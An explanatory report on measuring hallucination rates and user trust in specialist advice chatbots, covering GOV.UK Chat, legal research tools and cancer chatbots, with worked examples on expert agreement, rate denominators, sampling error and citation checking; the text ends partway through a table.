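# Measuring hallucination and user trust in specialist advice systems, and what trust scores say about accuracy

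## What is measured when an advice system is evaluated

An advice system is a language model, usually paired with a document collection, that answers users' questions in one specialist field, such as law, medicine, money or public services. In May 2026 the British government launched one in its GOV.UK app. Users ask a question in everyday language and get a conversational reply instead of searching about 80,000 pages of guidance, according to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026). Enock and Margetts found in *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) that 63% to 70% of UK adults, depending on the subject, trust chatbot information at least somewhat on matters like health, law and public services.

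Builders of advice systems publish figures on how often a system states falsehoods and how much its users trust it. For example, a company might report "3% hallucinations" and "trust 4.2 out of 5" for a chatbot that answers questions about welfare benefits. To interpret these figures, a reader needs to know what each one measures.

A hallucination is a statement that a system presents as fact but that is false or not supported by the cited or supplied source. To get a hallucination rate of 3%, evaluators must collect answers, determine the truth in each case and count the failures as a share of either answers or individual statements. To get a trust score of 4.2 out of 5, they must ask users to answer a question on a five-point scale and take the mean. The hallucination rate therefore comes from people or software checking the answers, while the trust score comes from people who mostly had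 no means of checking them. A score of 4.2 out of 5 does not mean that 84% of the answers were correct, because the points on the scale do not represent quantities of correct answers.

GOV.UK Chat is a close real-life counterpart, since benefits are among the subjects it covers. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports 90% accuracy, up from 76% at the earliest benchmark. Subject experts and automated tools did the marking. In a follow-up survey, 73% of app users found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. The app study analysed 45 survey responses, of which 73% would be 33 people. The team also measured trust, but the post gives no figure for it. Satisfaction is a poor substitute because it rose in testing when the team simulated faster replies.

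### How the system answers, and where errors enter

Most advice systems use retrieval, which means finding passages in a document collection and giving them to the model to answer from, rather than relying on the model's memory alone. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how one such system works. Before any questions arrive, the team filters the published guidance for current and authoritative pages, and software splits each page into sections, keeping the headings to preserve context. When a question arrives, a router classifies it, because a greeting, a request for advice and a factual question need different handling. A search step then compares the question with the sections by meaning, and a weighting scheme ranks some types of document higher. The model receives the best matches, with instructions to answer only from them and to cite them. One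 filter blocks inappropriate questions before this step, and another checks the reply afterwards.

Errors can enter at nearly every step. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a system like those used in industry and sorted its failures into sixteen types in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*. Four broad kinds are enough to describe the benefits chatbot's errors.

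The search may return the wrong document. When asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, Leung and colleagues' system missed the passage with the answer because it referred to the Philippines only as "the country". The search could also miss a benefits rule that applies only in Scotland if the word "Scotland" is in a heading that the software has cut off.

Even when the search succeeds, the model may misread what it finds. In another of their cases, the question was what sentences two defendants had received. The answer gave four years for one defendant, but for the other it gave a right to appeal within 30 days instead of the actual sentence of five years.

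A third kind is fabrication, a hallucination in which the model invents something. One patient's record described general good health, but when the model was asked to summarise the patient's medical history, its summary included Parkinson's disease with tremors.

The last kind, the omitted condition, is the hardest to classify. In May 2026 the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British body that publishes tax guidance, put common tax questions to GOV.UK Chat. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports one in which a pensioner with a £33,000 pension asks whether they need to give back their heating payment. The reply began, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." But the charge that recovers the payment depends on total taxable income, with a threshold of £35,000, so a pensioner with another £3,000 of taxable income would have to pay. The reply later suggested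 checking the threshold, but LITRG was concerned that users might stop reading after the first line.

The answer's first line is true for a person with no other income, so a checker looking for false statements might well pass it, but one who asks whether the pensioner got what she needed would fail it. The Government Digital Service uses the stricter test, and the answers it calls "inaccurate" often address only part of the question. The same chatbot could therefore have both a 3% hallucination rate and 90% accuracy. Reading "3% hallucinations" as "97% right" assumes that omissions are rare or harmless.

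How often each kind of error occurs depends on the system. *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with web search on 4,097 multiple-choice questions about public services, drawn from 576 government web pages in Canada, the United States and Australia. The best model got 78% right. Five volunteers with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 93% on a sample of 150 of the questions.

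The researchers then took every wrong answer and ran the question again, with search switched off and the correct page supplied. If the model still failed, they classified the error as one of comprehension. If it succeeded, they checked the log of the first attempt. In 34.5% of failures, averaged across models, the model had never searched. In another 37.6%, it had searched without finding the right page. In most of the remaining failures, the model had found the page but still answered wrongly. Comprehension errors made up only 2.3% to 4.8% of each model's failures.

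On this evidence, the benefits chatbot's builder should check the search step before how the model reads the documents. The figures do not apply directly to the chatbot, though. About a third of the counted failures came from skipping the search, which cannot happen in a chatbot that retrieves documents for every question. The test also shows almost nothing about fabrication, because a model that must choose among eight options has little room to invent anything.

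### Accuracy and faithfulness

An answer is accurate if it is correct, and faithful if it agrees with the documents supplied, whether or not those documents are correct. People often confuse accuracy with faithfulness because an answer that has one usually has the other.

Whether an answer is faithful to the system's documents and whether it is true are different questions when a document is wrong or out of date. If a benefits chatbot's collection still contains last year's savings limit, an answer that repeats that limit is faithful but false. The model might instead give the new limit, which it learned in training and which the collection doesn't support. A checker who compares answers with the collection will count the new limit as a hallucination and pass the old one, whereas a benefits adviser would mark the new limit correct and the old one wrong.

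Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace this confusion to the history of the word. Machine translation researchers first used it for output unrelated to the source text. In work on summarisation it came to cover anything the source did not support, even if true, and many later writers use it for any fluent falsehood. In their example, a model has a passage that gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher may call that reply a hallucination, but a researcher who tests general knowledge may not.

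The proposed remedy is to make the standard explicit by requiring the evaluator to name a reference world *W*, which defines what is true, and a conflict policy *P*, which determines what prevails when sources disagree. The evaluator splits an answer *y* to a question *x* into its separate claims *C(y)*, and a truth function *T* marks each claim true, false or unknown. The answer contains a hallucination if and only if *T(x, c)* = false for at least one claim *c* in *C(y)*.

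This is a useful discipline, but it leaves open how to classify "unknown" claims. For example, the benefits chatbot might add that claimants must bring two proofs of address when the guidance doesn't mention this. Under this definition the claim is a hallucination only if the reference world rules it out, whereas the definition from summarisation would count it as one anyway. Such additions are common enough to matter. Daitx and Amar (2025), in *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge*, tested models on questions about studying abroad and describe invented extra requirements as a characteristic failure. They scored accuracy and faithfulness separately because an answer can be correct overall and still contain details the references do not support. The open-source model in their comparison was among the best at staying on the question but the worst at staying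 within the references.

Groundedness and factual accuracy differ less in public services than elsewhere, because the official page is almost the final authority on the rule. Government Digital Service staff assess groundedness, factual accuracy and completeness separately, but they check facts against GOV.UK. An answer that repeats an error on a GOV.UK page can therefore pass on all three.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

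The 4.2 is a different kind of measurement because it measures trust. Trust is a user's expectation that the system will help in a situation where it might not, and trustworthiness is the property of the system that would justify that attitude. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) makes this distinction and notes that a user's expertise and personality also predict trust, so trustworthiness influences trust without determining it.

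The benefits chatbot shows how loosely trust scores and accuracy can be connected. Suppose the builder replaces some outdated pages and the hallucination rate falls from 6% to 3%. The system is now more trustworthy, but if no user had noticed the old errors, we wouldn't expect the trust score to change. Suppose a designer then adds an official-looking crest to the top of the screen, and the trust score rises to 4.5 even though the answers haven't changed.

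*Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) defines calibrated trust as trust that accurately reflects the technology's trustworthiness. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) defines warranted trust as trust caused by the system's trustworthiness. If a claimant trusts an excellent chatbot because of its crest, her trust is calibrated but not warranted, and it would stay the same if the answers got worse. A high trust score alongside a low hallucination rate therefore shows at most that trust matches the system's trustworthiness. The score is evidence about accuracy only if accuracy affects what users report.

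Reliance is what users do with advice, as opposed to what they say about it. One claimant may distrust a chatbot but follow its advice because the helpline is engaged, while another may rate it five out of five and then ring an adviser. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on decisions people make with AI advice. It distinguishes reliance from appropriate reliance, which means taking advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice.

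Good results do not prove that users relied on a system appropriately. If 3 answers in 100 are wrong, users who follow all 100 will be right 97 times without having told a right answer from a wrong one. Raees and Papangelis go further and argue that trust measurements do not inform appropriate reliance at all. Their review does not test that claim, because they chose studies that measured reliance objectively and did not pool results on how trust and reliance vary together.

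### Why specialist advice is the hard case

People ask a specialist advice system about things they do not know, and they often never learn whether the answer was right. A claimant who is wrongly told that she does not qualify for a benefit, and believes it, will not apply, so she never receives a decision that could reveal the error. She may still give the chatbot full marks for a quick, clear reply. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on questions about British public services, calls the harm from such errors "likely invisible" to the person who suffers it. When an error does come to light, as when an office reclaims an overpayment, the user may have given her trust rating months earlier.

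The subject matter makes things worse because government pages change constantly and are full of conditions that depend on age, nationality or income. A user may not think to mention the fact that changes her answer. Yet the eleven models that Majithia and colleagues tested without retrieval refused fewer than 2% of questions, so a refusal would seldom warn users that an answer might be unreliable. In an example that Liu and colleagues give in *CIVI*, New York's MyCity chatbot wrongly told business owners that they could fire workers who report harassment. The owners most likely to need that advice were those who didn't know enough employment law to catch the mistake.

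*How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2024) reports that in early tests some users believed they would be able to spot any inaccuracy, while others believed there could be none because the information came from GOV.UK. According to *Trust in automation* (2004), trust guides reliance when a complete understanding of the system is impractical. This is the case for most people with a benefits question.

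People disagree about whether a hallucination rate can be measured without experts. Some say it can, because software can check answers against documents or against known answers to test questions, at a volume no panel of specialists could manage. Others reply that someone qualified must still decide what the right answer is, including which conditions it must state. They also disagree about whether trust scores are evidence of accuracy. Some hold that trust tends to be higher where answers are better, because users pick up more than they can explain from links they have followed and advice that worked. Others hold that users who cannot judge the advice mostly rate its presentation, and that their scores also reflect how readily they trust.

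## Expert review as the standard for hallucination rates

In expert review, people qualified in the field read and grade a system's answers. The main argument for it is that an answer can pass every check a layperson would think of and still be wrong. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Hallucination-Free?*, a test of legal research tools. They asked one tool, Lexis+ AI, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten. It named a case whose citation led to a real decision. But Wilgarten is fictional, someone else wrote the decision, and it was far from notable.

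In another reply, Lexis+ AI presented a rule about car searches as good law and cited the decision that had overturned it. A lay checker who followed the link would find a genuine case on the right subject, but a lawyer who read the case would see that the rule no longer applies.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that whether a source supports a legal claim depends on the jurisdiction, the date, the court and the stage of proceedings, so citing a real source does little to show that the claim is supported. Benefits advice has the same problem, since a page that is right for a claimant in England may be wrong for one in Scotland. Software can check whether a cited case exists, but on this view an expert must still judge whether it applies.

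### How reviewers arrive at a rate

Magesh and colleagues documented each step of their procedure, starting with their 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation, and 70 concerned differences between jurisdictions or recent changes in the law. Another 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers preregistered the study by publicly filing the questions and the plan before running the test, so they could not pick out the questions that the tools failed.

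The questions were preregistered, but they were not meant to be typical. The researchers deliberately chose hard ones to test vendors' claims to have solved hallucination, and they warn that their result does not estimate the rate in lawyers' everyday use. The builder of a benefits chatbot could estimate the rate its own users encounter by drawing a random sample from its logs, which outside researchers rarely have.

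The next step is to write a marking scheme. Magesh and colleagues marked each response for correctness and, if it was correct, for grounding. For example, if the question is whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, "yes" with a citation to *Obergefell v. Hodges* is correct and grounded. "Yes" with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is correct but misgrounded, and "yes" with no citation is correct but ungrounded. They counted a response as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded, and counted refusals and ungrounded answers as incomplete.

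Such choices affect the hallucination rate. This scheme counts an incomplete answer as correct if everything in it is true, whereas the Government Digital Service would call many such answers inaccurate. The scheme is stricter than a faithfulness check, though. If the search step retrieves a case from the wrong jurisdiction and the model cites it, the answer fails even though it agrees with the retrieved documents.

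Someone must then check that different people get the same results when they use the scheme. Three people did the first marking. A fourth marked a random sample of 48 responses using only the written criteria, without seeing the earlier marks. The two sets of marks agreed on 41 of the 48 responses (85.4%).

### Agreement between experts

Raw agreement flatters markers, because two people who assigned labels at random would sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *A* is the observed agreement and *E* is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each marker uses each label, then

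*κ* = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*).

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Magesh and colleagues report a kappa of 0.77, which implies that their markers would have agreed about 37% of the time by chance and achieved 77% of the possible improvement over that rate.

Correcting for chance can greatly lower the measured agreement. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, had pairs of medical experts judge 114 sections of chatbot answers to health questions. Both experts found an error in 90 sections, both found none in 2, and they split on 22, so they agreed on 81% of sections. But 89% of the experts' judgements were "error", and two people who said "error" at random that often would agree about 80% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a close relative of kappa, was 0.05.

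Cecil and Freedman sent the experts mostly sections that someone had already flagged, so nearly all of them contained an error and agreement had little room to exceed chance. The low kappa therefore doesn't show that the experts were careless. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) reports a kappa of −0.01 on one measure even though 97% of the scores were identical. Readers need the raw agreement and the counts as well as the kappa.

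Where the labels are less lopsided, agreement between clinicians ranges from moderate to very good. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judged whether open answers were correct and agreed on 80% to 89% of them, with kappas of 0.56 to 0.66. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), six clinicians used a written rubric to rate how chatbots handled suicide risk and reached a reliability of 0.77. Two medically trained markers applied narrowly defined labels in *ClinHallu* (2026) and reached kappas of 0.82 to 0.92. Narrow questions seem to produce more agreement than broad ones, though these studies differ in too many other ways to prove it.

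When markers disagree, another expert usually adjudicates the disputed cases, but this doesn't catch errors that every marker missed. Cecil and Freedman's first markers were a mix of medical professionals, students and AI researchers. They were unanimous on 77% of the sections that contained claims, but they agreed that there was an error in only six of those sections. The researchers then used a language model to check for errors too, and sent adjudicators 834 sections where the markers disagreed or the model's result differed from theirs. In 70% of comparisons between a first marker and a medical expert, the marker had passed a section that the expert failed. The reverse happened in under 3%.

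The 70% figure suggests that a rate based on one reading of each answer will be too low, but it covers only suspect sections, so it is not the share of all errors that markers miss. Adjudicators can also disagree. When medical experts and professional fact-checkers ruled on the same sections, they reached the same verdict on 73% of them.

### The legal tools, then and now

Magesh and colleagues judged that Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. Lexis+ AI gave accurate, grounded answers to 65% of the questions, Westlaw's tool to about 42%, and Ask Practical Law AI to about 19%. Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low mainly because 62% of its responses were incomplete.

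Westlaw's poor result may be partly due to the length of its answers, which averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. A longer answer contains more statements that could be wrong. But faulty reasoning contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations, often when the retrieved documents looked relevant. In the public-services test in *CIVI*, by contrast, models that had the right page seldom misunderstood it. Court opinions are harder to read than government guidance because they set out the losing side's arguments at length before rejecting them.

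The researchers ran their tests between March and May 2024. *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, an article on the legal technology site LLRX, calls the study "old and outdated" and criticises people who still cite it against vendors in 2026. A second LLRX article, *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), points out that the study covers neither Lexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, nor Westlaw's CoCounsel, released that August. Thomson Reuters also said its internal testing had shown a lower hallucination rate.

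The objection to the numbers is correct, and 17% to 33% should not be quoted as the error rate of today's legal research tools. *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026) still cites that range when it describes such tools. But the study did establish that vendors' claims of "hallucination-free" citations were misleading when the vendors made them.

The current rate is much harder to determine. In April 2026 a US appeals court found false quotations and misleading arguments in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, even though the brief cited real authorities. Serious errors can still get through, but one brief isn't enough to calculate a rate. The public tracker cited in *Commit or Abstain?* lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. It can't be used to calculate a rate either, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings had no errors, and the high count for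 2026 may simply reflect more lawyers using the tools. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) reviews the research on legal AI and finds that evaluations appear slowly, measure different tasks and test particular tools at one point in time.

In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) gave three models 21 essay questions under three kinds of prompt, producing 189 answers. Law faculty members graded the essays, and a law school graduate then checked every mention of a law or precedent. A mention counted as false if its name or number matched nothing real, or if a quotation contradicted the original. In total, 381 of 2,575 mentions of laws (14.8%) and 295 of 441 mentions of precedents (66.9%) were false.

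A single "legal hallucination rate" would have hidden that gap, because combining the two gives 22%, which is too high for laws and far too low for precedents. However, one person checked all the citations, so there is no agreement statistic, and the models (GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus) were already old when the paper appeared. The models also had no search tool, so the figures are weak evidence about products that retrieve cases from a database.

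### What the rate is a share of

Suppose reviewers mark a benefits chatbot's responses to 200 questions and find 150 right answers, 30 wrong answers and 20 refusals. The answers contain 1,000 separate claims, of which 40 are false. The builder could then report any of four hallucination rates.

| Share of | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 30 / 200 | 15% |
| Attempted answers | 30 / 180 | 16.7% |
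| Claims | 40 / 1,000 | 4% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 30 / 50 | 60% |

Researchers use all four. Magesh and colleagues' 17% to 33% is a share of all questions, and they separately report the rate among direct answers. The two rates are close when a system rarely refuses to answer, but some systems refuse often. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes a test in which one model declined 52% of the questions and another declined 1%. The first model's rate among attempted answers is about twice its rate among all questions.

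In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) measured hallucination rates for both claims and answers. They used software to compare each claim with answers that legal experts had validated. In their test on European data protection law, a system built on GPT-5 hallucinated in 1.5% of claims but 20.1% of answers. The rate for answers was higher because each answer contained about 18 claims. If each claim had an independent 1.5% chance of being hallucinated, about 24% of answers would contain at least one hallucination. When the researchers counted only claims that contradicted the validated answer, and not those that merely lacked support, the rates fell to 0.9% of claims and 10.7% of answers.

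Choosing between a rate per claim and a rate per answer can reverse a ranking. In the same test, a system built on GPT-4 had a lower rate per claim than one built on the open model Mixtral (2.9% against 3.4%) but a higher rate per answer (30.9% against 20.1%), partly because the GPT-4 system wrote longer answers. A rate per claim also doesn't measure how useful the answers are. In the Japanese study, with no examples or statutes in the prompt, 11.7% of GPT-4o's legal references were false, compared with 34.7% of o3's. But GPT-4o made only 103 references, while o3 made 681, and GPT-4o's essays scored 16 out of 100, compared with 30 for o3's.

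The 60% figure follows the definition used in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a knowledge test from the model benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. It measures how often a model answers wrongly when it should have admitted that it did not know. This is useful but easy to misread. A chatbot with 190 right answers, 10 wrong ones and no refusals would score 100%, although it makes a third as many errors as the chatbot in the table.

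A study of cancer chatbots shows how much refusals can matter. In *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025) put 62 questions in Japanese to six chatbots. Two searched the curated pages of Japan's Cancer Information Service, two searched Google, and two had no retrieval. The curated pages covered half the questions. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained invented names, incorrect information or claims without evidence, or if it risked medical harm.

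| Chatbot | Questions answered | Answers with a hallucination | Share of all 62 questions | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated pages, GPT-4 | 22 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Curated pages, GPT-3.5 | 30 | 2 | 3% | 7% |
| Google search, GPT-4 | 30 | 8 | 13% | 27% |
| Google search, GPT-3.5 | 50 | 14 | 23% | 28% |
| No retrieval, GPT-4 | 62 | 23 | 37% | 37% |
| No retrieval, GPT-3.5 | 62 | 25 | 40% | 40% |

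GPT-4 with Google hallucinated on a much smaller share of all questions than GPT-3.5 with Google, mostly because it refused to answer more often. Among the questions each one answered, their hallucination rates were almost the same. One of the paper's tables reports rates of 2% for the curated chatbots and 18% for the Google ones as shares of questions that received responses, but these are shares of all questions. As shares of answers, the rates are about 4% and 28%.

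The curated source reduced hallucinations largely by making the chatbots refuse to answer. The chatbots using it answered none of the 31 questions its pages did not cover, and those questions produced 17 of the Google chatbots' 22 hallucinations. But the curated GPT-4 chatbot also refused 9 questions that its pages did cover.

Some published hallucination figures can't be read as a share of answers. Daitx and Amar evaluated study-abroad advice from 14 models for the education company ApplyBoard and report a "hallucination" index from 0.23 to 0.37. Automated metrics, not student advisers, scored the answers. For every model, the index is within 0.03 of the plain average of three scores: lack of faithfulness, lack of relevance, and the amount of unsupported or contradictory content. An off-topic answer can therefore raise the index without containing a falsehood, so an index of 0.23 does not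 mean that 23% of the answers were wrong.

### How far a sample can be trusted

A rate from a sample also carries sampling error. If experts mark 100 answers and find no errors, the true rate could still be about 3%, because a system with that rate would have about a 5% chance (0.97^100) of giving 100 answers without an error. As a rule of thumb, when there are no errors in *n* answers, the upper limit on the true rate at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*. The curated GPT-4 chatbot had no hallucinations in 22 answers, so its true rate could be as high as about 13%.

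With 202 questions, Magesh and colleagues' 33% figure for Westlaw has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 27% to 40%, and their 17% figure has an interval of roughly 12% to 23%. The intervals do not overlap, so Westlaw's tool is unlikely to have done worse by chance alone. Detecting smaller differences takes much larger samples. If the benefits chatbot's builder finds 3 errors in 100 answers, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to over 8%. Estimating it to within one percentage point would take about 1,100 answers.

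Claims from the same answer are not independent, because one bad document can spoil several of them. A thousand claims from 200 answers therefore provide less information than a thousand independent observations. A larger sample also doesn't correct for unrepresentative questions, so even a very precise rate on bar exam questions may not hold for other questions.

### What expert review costs

Marking 1,100 answers twice, at an assumed 20 minutes each, would take qualified reviewers more than 700 hours. Reviewers of legal answers have to read the cited cases, and Magesh and colleagues also had to paste every question into the commercial tools by hand. This workload gives researchers a reason to drop the second marker. Choi and colleagues had one expert grade each subject, citing money and time. The abstract of the cancer study describes two clinicians reviewing independently, but its methods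 section describes one reviewer who consulted a physician about ambiguous answers. Without a second set of marks, a reader can't tell how much of a hallucination rate reflects one person's judgement.

Expert review is also slow. Magesh and colleagues' article appeared in a journal in April 2025, about a year after most of the testing, and by then Lexis had released Protégé. Some of Lexis+ AI's responses changed even during the study. A builder that updates its model every few months would have to pay for new marking each time or quote a rate for a system it no longer runs.

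Still, these are mostly reasons to use expert review sparingly. Disagreement among experts limits how precise a rate can be, but it gives no reason to think that unqualified markers would be more accurate. Some errors, however, can be found without an expert. Nishisako and colleagues say that about two-thirds of the hallucinations they found were plain factual errors, such as names that do not exist, which they confirmed against the cancer service's website and medical guidelines. They relied on an experienced physician for the remaining third, which were confident statements without medical evidence. A builder with a limited budget could use experts only to write the marking scheme, rule on such statements and mark a random sample, then use that sample to correct the rate from a cheaper automated grader.

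## Checking answers against documents and databases

Much of what an expert reviewer checks is already written down, so a layperson or a program could look it up. For example, the current rate of a benefit is on an official page, and a court decision is in a law report. The person or program splits an answer into separate claims or citations, looks each one up in a trusted record and counts the failures. A builder can repeat this on thousands of answers after every model update, and anyone with the same record can check the count. But the count can be wrong if the record has gaps, and a lookup doesn't answer every question an expert would ask.

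### Splitting an answer into claims

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for current claim-by-claim checking in *FActScore*. They found whole sentences too coarse a unit. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported ones. The researchers therefore split each answer into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. If *A* is the list of atomic facts in an answer *y*, and *C* is the source chosen as the standard, the answer's score is

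*f*(*y*) = (number of facts in *A* that *C* supports) / (number of facts in *A*).

For each answer *y*, *f*(*y*) is the share of its claims that the source supports. A model's FActScore is the mean of *f*(*y*) over the prompts it answers. If a benefits chatbot makes five claims and the guidance supports four, that answer scores 0.8.

Min and colleagues asked models for biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers to check each fact against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 58.3% of the facts from ChatGPT and 71.5% of those from PerplexityAI, which had a search engine. Those models are long out of date. The researchers also tested an automated method, in which software retrieved passages from Wikipedia and a language model checked whether they supported each fact. It estimated the human scores with an error of under 2%. The researchers ran it on 6,500 biographies, which would have cost $26,000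 to check by hand, at about $4 each.

The score is based on the assumptions that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally and that the source does not contradict itself. These assumptions hold fairly well for biographies checked against Wikipedia, but not for benefits advice. A claimant could lose her benefit because of a wrong savings limit and a bus fare because of a wrong office closing time, but each error counts as one unsupported fact. If the source collection includes both last year's page and this year's, it supports two different savings limits.

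Min and colleagues also point out that the score measures precision, not recall. It checks only the atomic facts in the answer, so leaving out a condition does not lower the score. The winter fuel answer that worried LITRG would not score lower for stating the income threshold too late or omitting it. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test of legal AI agents, puts omitted exceptions in a separate category from invented sources and misapplied ones. Someone who knows the field has to list what the answer should contain before a checker can detect omissions.

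A true claim can be marked unsupported if the checker looks in the wrong place. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 PerplexityAI claims that had been marked unsupported and found that three had been marked wrongly. One was the claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*. This fact is missing from Arbore's Wikipedia page but appears on the newspaper's page.

### Tests that supply the document

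Faithfulness tests avoid that problem by giving the model a document and checking its answer against the same text. Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection software, runs a public leaderboard based on such a test. It asks each model to summarise more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and finance, using only the information in each article. Vectara's detector scores each summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Refusals don't count as hallucinations, so Vectara publishes each model's hallucination rate alongside the share of articles it summarised.

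When Vectara launched the current version in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a much more capable model, was at 13.6%. Vectara also found higher rates for longer and more technical articles, so a builder whose guidance is long and technical should expect a higher rate than the average.

Google DeepMind (2024) designed a similar test, FACTS Grounding, but it treats evasive answers differently. Language models judge whether a response addresses the user's request as well as whether the document supports it. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, so it failed 31% of the time, more than twice its failure rate on Vectara's test. The tests use different documents, tasks and rules, so neither figure is the model's general hallucination rate. According to a newsletter by Doroshenko, GPT-5.2 led FACTS Grounding by March 2026,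 with 76.17%.

The detector can also be wrong about whether a summary is faithful. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a paper written partly at Vectara, proposes a grader that uses hallucinations people have labelled in other models' responses to the same articles. Its results matched human judgements notably better than those of existing automated methods. A builder who quotes a faithfulness rate should therefore name the detector as well as the test.

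### Real sources that do not support the claim

Most advice systems find their own sources, so a checker has to confirm both that a cited source exists and that it supports the claim. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *HalluHard*. They put together 950 starting questions on law, medical guidelines, research papers and programming. To limit costs, they scored a range of models on 500 of these, with two follow-up questions each. Outside programming, the models had to cite a source for every factual claim. Software then extracted claims from the answers, found the cited sources, downloaded the full text where it could and judged each claim against it.

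Reading the full text matters because an earlier and widely used checker, SAFE, uses only the short extracts that a search engine returns. It can reject a true claim because the supporting passage is deep in a PDF, or accept a false one because an extract sounds similar. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, a model claimed that SimpleQA, a set of test questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge, and cited a real paper about it. But according to that paper, the answers to the questions must not change over time.

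The results for questions about research papers show how different the two failure rates can be.

| Model | Reference wrong or non-existent | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Web search removed most of the bad references but left many claims that the cited papers did not support. A checker that only confirmed references would have reported a failure rate of 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 with search and missed most of its failures. These rates are high partly because the test was designed to be hard, with half of the research questions drawn from papers with few citations. Search helped less in law, where it cut Claude Opus 4.5's overall rate from 44.8% to 33.0%, while GPT-5.2 Thinking's rose slightly, from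 33.5% to 35.6%.

To test the software, two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten answers about research papers, which took them around ten hours. They agreed with each other on whether the source supported the claim 92.5% of the time. The software matched their joint verdict 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. On this small sample, the software matched the students nearly as often as they agreed with each other. But it differed from them on about 12% of claims, so its results alone cannot establish whether a benefits chatbot's true hallucination rate is 3% or 6%.

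### Checking the citations in legal documents

Legal citations look ideal for automatic checking because each one identifies a specific decision in a specific volume. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tracked fabrication over time by giving eight ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, the same 92 requests to draft legal documents. They looked up the resulting case citations, over 8,000 in all, in CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, and Westlaw, a commercial one. They counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed or if the reference belonged to a case with a different name.

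The rate fell from around 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, a statistically significant increase (*p* = 0.001). GPT-4o had the lowest rate even though it cited the most obscure cases, which are harder to get right, so the increase doesn't seem to come from newer models citing more obscure cases. Newer models also put more citations in each document, so a user has more to check even when the rate stays the same.

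The researchers wrote their prompts by working backwards from court filings that contained AI hallucinations, so 6.57% may be higher than the rate for ordinary requests. But it is too low as a measure of all citation errors, because a real case counts as correct even when it is cited for something that isn't in it.

Liu and colleagues then asked whether AI could catch such errors. They took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022, when AI-written text was unlikely, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 statements by language models about what a case had decided, after checking each against Westlaw. In the full set, 1,107 of 4,499 citations contained an error. GPT-5 checked a test portion of the excerpts as an agent, choosing its own steps. It could search CourtListener and the web and read opinions, with a limit of 30 steps per excerpt.

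| Type of error | How it looks in a brief | Share GPT-5 found |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | The reference leads to no case | 100% |
| Case name mismatch | The name and the reference belong to different cases | 100% |
| Misquotation | A word or two in a quotation is wrong | 95.2% |
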